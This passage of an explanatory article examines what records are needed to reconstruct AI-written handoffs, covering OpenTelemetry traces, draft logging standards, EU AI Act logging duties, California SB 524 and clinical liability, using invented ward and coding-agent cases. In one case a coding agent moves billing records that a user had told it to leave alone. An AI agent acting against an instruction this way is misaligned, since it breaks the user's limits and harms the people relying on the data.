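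| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.34% | 42.8% |
| Structured list | 92.76% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.51% | 57.9% |

The structured list worked better than prose of about the same length, even with a capable model as the reader. This was partly because some prose summaries were cut short and some lists had extra help with the required headings. Among tasks with neither problem, the list still led by about three percentage points. But an older model wrote both, and a newer one might have written equally useful prose, so the result doesn't contradict the rerun with Terra.

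The full history gave the best results, which suggests that both kinds of summary lost useful information. Even with it, GPT-5.4 failed at least one requirement in more than 40% of the tasks. A good handoff did not guarantee good work either. In one task, the list showed that an earlier model had already changed a delivery address, but two of the six models that Li and colleagues tested changed it again. An investigator who read only that handoff would find nothing wrong.

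People who take over a task can also ask questions, which the game did not allow. Patterson and colleagues counted 75 questions in 16 shift changes at mission control. Eight of them, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to catch errors.

A follow-up to the game could test how much this matters. A second group of students could take over the unfinished games, some with the original player available to answer questions and some with only a report. The researchers could vary whether the report showed its conflicts and count how often the new players went to the wrong room.

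## What logs and laws require when AI text is handed on

In the invented ward case, suppose the patient's family asks what Carla had in front of her when she gave the blood thinner. The hospital can produce the summary Ben signed, because it belongs to the medical record. But the signed text can't show whether the software left out the doctor's instruction or Ben deleted it, and who has to explain the omission depends on which happened. To find out, the hospital needs records it may not have kept.

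### Records for one dropped instruction

Ana's note contained the doctor's instruction to hold the blood thinner. The table lists the records an inquiry would want, with invented details of what they might show.

| Record | What it shows here | What stays uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| The chart as it stood at 22:45 | Ana's note was there, and the drug order was still active | Whether the software could have found the instruction at all |
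| The text and instruction sent to the model | The model received Ana's note and a limit of 60 words | Whether an earlier step removed the note before the model began writing |
| The model's version and settings | Which model wrote the draft | Which other patients' summaries need checking |
| The first draft | "20:00 dose not given", without the reason | Whether the software or Ben left out the reason |
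| The edits | Ben changed nothing | Whether he began a correction and lost it |
| Who signed, and when | Ben, at 22:52 | Who confirmed the text, and how long he had |
| Who received the summary, and what they opened | Carla opened the summary and the medication screen, but not Ana's note | Whether she saw the instruction and ignored it |

If the hospital kept only the signed summary, Ben would appear to have written a report that omitted an instruction he knew about. The first draft would show that the software left the instruction out and Ben didn't notice. That is a lesser fault on his part, and the company must also explain the omission. If the signing times show that Ben signed all eight summaries between 22:45 and 22:52, he had less than a minute for each, and the ward manager should explain why.

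Comparing the first draft with the signed version shows the net change, but not the edits made in between. In the London diabetes case, the NHS said that a staff member had started to correct the false entry and then saved the original by mistake. The two versions would have been identical, as if nobody had noticed the error, so only a history of the edits could confirm the NHS's account.

The text that the model received matters because software often selects from the chart before the model starts to write. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a clinical summariser that does this in a separate stage, scoring each sentence of the record and keeping a fixed proportion of them. Later stages write a draft, look for statements that the record doesn't support, and repair them. If the software saved the result of every stage, an investigator could see whether the instruction disappeared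 during selection or writing.

A hospital can't recover a missing draft by running the software again. The chart will have changed, the company may have replaced the model, and even the same model can write different text from the same input. Some models accept a "seed", a number meant to make results repeatable, but it only makes the same result more likely, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

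### What an agent's trace contains

That document comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software logs a common format. Its conventions for generative AI cover traces, which are timed records of what a system did. Each step, such as a call to a model or the use of a tool, gets its own record, called a span. The conventions specify which details a span should include:

| Detail | Status in the conventions |
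|---|---|
| Type of operation and the model's provider | Required |
| Model requested and session identifier | Required if available |
| Model that answered, amount of text in and out, and why the model stopped writing | Recommended |
| Name of the tool used | Recommended |
| Instructions, input and output of the model | Off unless someone turns it on |
| What the agent told the tool to do, and the result | Off unless someone turns it on |

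Priya's coding agent lost her instruction to leave the billing records alone until Friday. A trace with the default settings might show that a model read 150,000 tokens and wrote 900 at 13:10. An investigator could guess that the software had compacted the session, but would find neither Priya's instruction nor the summary that left it out. The trace would also show that the agent used a database tool at 18:05, but not which records it moved.

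The default details can still help. If the model stopped because it reached its length limit, the trace should record that, which might explain why the end of a summary is missing. The trace should also record both the model the software requested and the model that answered, so it could reveal a switch to a weaker summariser. In Chen's experiments, such a switch made an agent break more rules.

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because prompts and outputs are often large and may contain private information, and the engineers who monitor a system's speed may not need to read them. For live systems that handle a lot of data or sensitive information, the conventions recommend storing the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. But the document still has a to-do note where it should explain how to write those references. A company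 can invent its own method, though an outside investigator may then need help to match a model call with its text.

These conventions were unfinished in late 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* redirects readers to a separate repository, which opened in June. As of 21 August, the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems. Companies can already use the conventions, but field names may change. A trace also contains only the steps that developers have set their software to record.

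OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the format to whole agents. Agents' traces can include planning and tool use, but Wang points out that they don't reveal a model's private reasoning. An investigator could therefore learn that the agent planned and then used the database tool, but not why it considered the billing records ready to move.

Even a trace that included all the text would not show what the people knew. It could show that Tom typed "continue", but not whether he had read the summary or what Priya had told him when she left. Software could also record how long the summary stayed on his screen. He can't have read it properly in two seconds, but even if it was there for three minutes, he may have been away from his desk.

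It is even harder to record whether the incoming worker understood the handoff. The best evidence is the worker's own account of the plan, which I-PASS requires but a trace of model calls doesn't contain. An organisation could ask Tom to type a sentence saying what he will do next and what he must avoid. If he wrote "move billing tonight", Priya could correct him before leaving, and the sentence would later show what he had believed.

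### The draft standard on AI logging

ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard for logs in AI systems. Unlike OpenTelemetry's conventions, it doesn't prescribe a fixed format. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German association for electrical engineering, summarises the draft as it stood in December 2025. Three kinds of event trigger a log entry:

- normal operation
- automatic checks of performance or safety
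- intervention by a user or operator

The draft calls for error details such as a code, a message, the severity and the steps the system took to recover. It also calls for times, the part of the system involved and, where privacy rules permit, the user's identity.

This works better for a system that crashes than for one that writes an incomplete summary. When the ward's software left out the doctor's instruction, it detected no error. It had read the chart and produced a draft of the right length, so the log could record a successful operation. The log would have gained an entry if Ben had corrected the draft, but he didn't. A log could therefore include everything on VDE's list and still not show an investigator the omission. To find it, the hospital would also need the chart and the draft.

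Under the draft standard, organisations should also keep logs for the long term only if a law or regulation requires it, and should decide who may read, change or delete them. These access rights matter in a dispute, because a log that the software's supplier can edit without anyone noticing is weak evidence about the supplier's own product.

Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor its European companion, EN 18229-1, was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication, and Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the German version as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. EN 18229-1 was at an earlier stage, in which national bodies collect comments. The British draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May.

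The companion standard will probably matter more to suppliers. Smith explains that a supplier who follows a European standard of this kind is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act (a "presumption of conformity"). The Act's article on logs is short and general, so in practice the standard may determine what suppliers record.

### Whether a summary tool counts as high-risk

The AI Act requires logs only from systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The text below follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the changes of July 2026.

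Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Those laws include the medical device rules. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says that most medical devices with AI need such an assessment and are therefore high-risk, though some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this category.

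A ward's summary tool is high-risk by this route only if it counts as a medical device or is part of one. That depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The maker of a tool that condenses the chart to save nurses time could fairly argue that it isn't a device. A tool that also recommends care, as the Taiwanese shift reports do, would be closer to the decision-support software that Taylor Wessing gives as an example of a high-risk device, though either tool could omit the instruction about the blood thinner.

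The July 2026 changes, known as the Digital Omnibus, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Suppose an intensive care monitor has a built-in feature that summarises the patient's night for the next shift. Under Article 6(1a), the feature is not a safety component if it is used only for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience that are unrelated to safety. But under Article 6(1b), it still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

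The maker could argue that the summary only assists a nurse, who can still read the full record. The patient's lawyer could reply that the nurse gave a dangerous dose because of what the summary omitted. An introductory passage in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) favours the maker, because it requires a safety function to be part of the provider's intended purpose. Article 6(1b) itself favours the patient, because it is based on the consequences of failure. The second reading seems better for a summary that nurses use to decide on drugs, but it is open to dispute.

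The other route, Article 6(2), covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Cooley gives employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure as examples. Meeting recaps and ordinary shift reports don't obviously fit. A tool that summarises outages at a power company might come closer if it has a safety role.

A system on the list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a person's assessment. A company could plausibly describe many summaries as preparation, but that claim would be weaker for a summary that strongly influences the reader's decision. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people.

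A company that relies on this exemption has to document its reasons before selling the system and enter it in an EU database. Cooley reports that the European Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states refused. Registration at least lets outsiders see who has claimed the exemption. A ward tool that is neither a device nor on the list doesn't have to be registered, so its maker's reasoning may never become public.

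### Articles 12, 19 and 26

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation. The article does not specifically mention drafts, prompts or edits.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 12 has no similar rule requiring logs to name the nurse who checks an AI summary.

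Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides differently. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a hospital that deploys such a system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

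Keeping logs for six months may be enough for a ward accident that staff notice the same night, but it is short for a clinic note that another doctor first relies on a year later. Families also often bring negligence claims years after the event. A hospital could argue that six months satisfies the law, but the phrase about the system's purpose gives a regulator grounds to demand longer retention. Logs that support a medical record should arguably last as long as the record.

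The people in the dispute also do not get the logs automatically. Article 21 lets a public authority obtain a provider's logs if it gives reasons. Carla and the patient's family would need another legal route, such as a court order.

None of these logging duties applied yet in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus had postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
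| Uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older summary tool for years without the new logs.

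The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The device industry failed to get its products governed by device law alone in the Omnibus, but Taylor Wessing notes that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would largely do this. A hospital that wants to be able to reconstruct a handoff would do better to require the records it needs in its supplier contract than to wait for the Act.

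### California keeps the first draft

California has a narrower law that deals directly with AI drafts. Police there can use software that turns body camera audio into a draft report. Much like a handoff note, the report then passes to people who were not at the scene, including detectives, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, making California the first US state to require police to disclose AI drafting, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

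The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws. For each official report written partly or wholly with AI, the law requires:

- a prominent statement that AI helped to write it, with the name of every program used
- the officer's signature, confirming that the officer reviewed it and that the facts are true
- the first draft, kept for as long as the official report
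- an audit trail, kept equally long, that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio it drew on

Suppose the AI draft says that a suspect "reached for his waistband" and the signed report says the same. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft and the video can see that the phrase came from the software and check whether the suspect did it. The officer can't claim to have typed the phrase from memory as a personal observation. If the draft had said "raised his hands", the officer would have to explain the change.

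The law still leaves several of the records in the ward table optional. It requires the name of the program but not the model's version or the prompt. The audit trail must identify the footage, but this section of the law doesn't set a period for keeping it. It also doesn't require a record of how long the officer spent on the review or of edits between the first and last drafts.

An earlier version of the bill would have required police to keep every draft, LegiPlex reports. The state assembly then narrowed the audit trail as well, according to *Law enforcement agencies*, a California Legislature analysis of the bill. If an agency keeps only one draft, the first is probably the right one, since only that draft is entirely the software's work.

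Public defenders sponsored the bill because police accounts often become what their association's director, Kate Chatfield, called "the default truth" in a statement released by the California State Senate. Diagnoses in medical records are often treated the same way, as the London man with the false diabetes entry found.

Under SB 524, a draft is not the officer's statement. This addresses officers' objection to keeping drafts, which is that if they remove a false statement, a lawyer could present the draft as an earlier version of their story. The officer is still answerable for everything in the signed report, including mistakes left over from the draft.

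This is a sensible division, and a hospital could adopt a similar one by labelling stored drafts as unsigned software output. The protection is limited because the law does not require courts to ignore drafts, so a lawyer could still use one to argue that an officer approved the software's words without thinking. But the record would also include the officer's corrections, which are a careful signer's best evidence of having read the text.

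### Clinical notes in the United States and Britain

In both the United States and Britain, a clinician who signs an AI-drafted note can still be sued for ordinary negligence, and a hospital can also be liable for its employees' negligence. The claim against the clinician depends mainly on whether they took reasonable care, so "the software wrote it" is a poor defence on its own. It would be better to argue that most competent colleagues would have missed the same error in the time available, which the patient-message simulation makes plausible.

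To make that argument, the doctor would need the draft, the signing times and some evidence of which errors colleagues catch. The hospital and the supplier control these records, and they could share the blame if the records show that they gave the doctor too little time or a faulty product.

Medical device rules also rely on the clinician's review. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Whether a handoff tool qualifies depends on its design, and one that only condenses a chart may not make recommendations. Great Britain's exemption for AI scribes that summarise consultations also depends on a clinician's review.

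This is a reasonable basis for lighter rules if the review works, so regulators should also want evidence that it catches errors, including omissions. A hospital that stored the drafts could compare a sample with the chart and count how many serious errors the signers corrected.

### Privacy, storage and surveillance

A log of full prompts and drafts copies the most private parts of a medical record, and thieves or curious staff could get at that copy. Hospitals can reduce this risk by storing the text separately from the technical trace, as OpenTelemetry recommends, and by giving fewer people access to the text. If the record system keeps old versions of the chart, they can also save a reference to the version the model read instead of copying it.

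Suppliers may also want to use the text to improve their products. SB 524 forbids them to sell or share police data, but lets them access it to improve accuracy and fix faults. Patients might reasonably want a stricter rule for their data, though a company that can never see its software's mistakes will find them harder to correct.

Keeping the input, draft and signed version of every ward report would take little storage. The three Taiwanese hospitals produced about 327,000 reports in three months. If each report's records took up 100 kilobytes, a high estimate for plain text, the total would be about 33 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone.

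The objection is stronger for agents, which resend much of their working text with every call to the model. A million tokens is roughly four megabytes, so an agent that made 500 calls with a full window of that size would produce two gigabytes in one session if the software saved the whole window each time. Saving each message once, and recording which messages went into each call, would cut this to a few megabytes. An investigator could still rebuild what the model read, as long as the software also saved every compaction summary.

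The effect on staff is the hardest problem to solve. If logs included nurses' names, which the Taiwanese researchers lacked, a manager could offer training to a nurse who never edits drafts, or rank the ward by seconds per draft and discipline the slowest. Nurses would soon learn to keep a summary open while doing something else, or to change a word in every draft. They would then appear careful in the logs, and an inquiry could no longer tell who had checked.

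Many hospitals already record who opens a patient's chart, and US health privacy rules require them to log activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Staff may accept this logging because hospitals use it mainly to catch snooping. Reviewing how staff check AI drafts is a different purpose, so a hospital should agree on the limits with them first. It could store names separately from drafts and reconnect the two only after an incident or for an agreed audit, recording who asked and why. Ben should also be able to see his own records, since they may be the only proof that he had less than a minute to read the draft.
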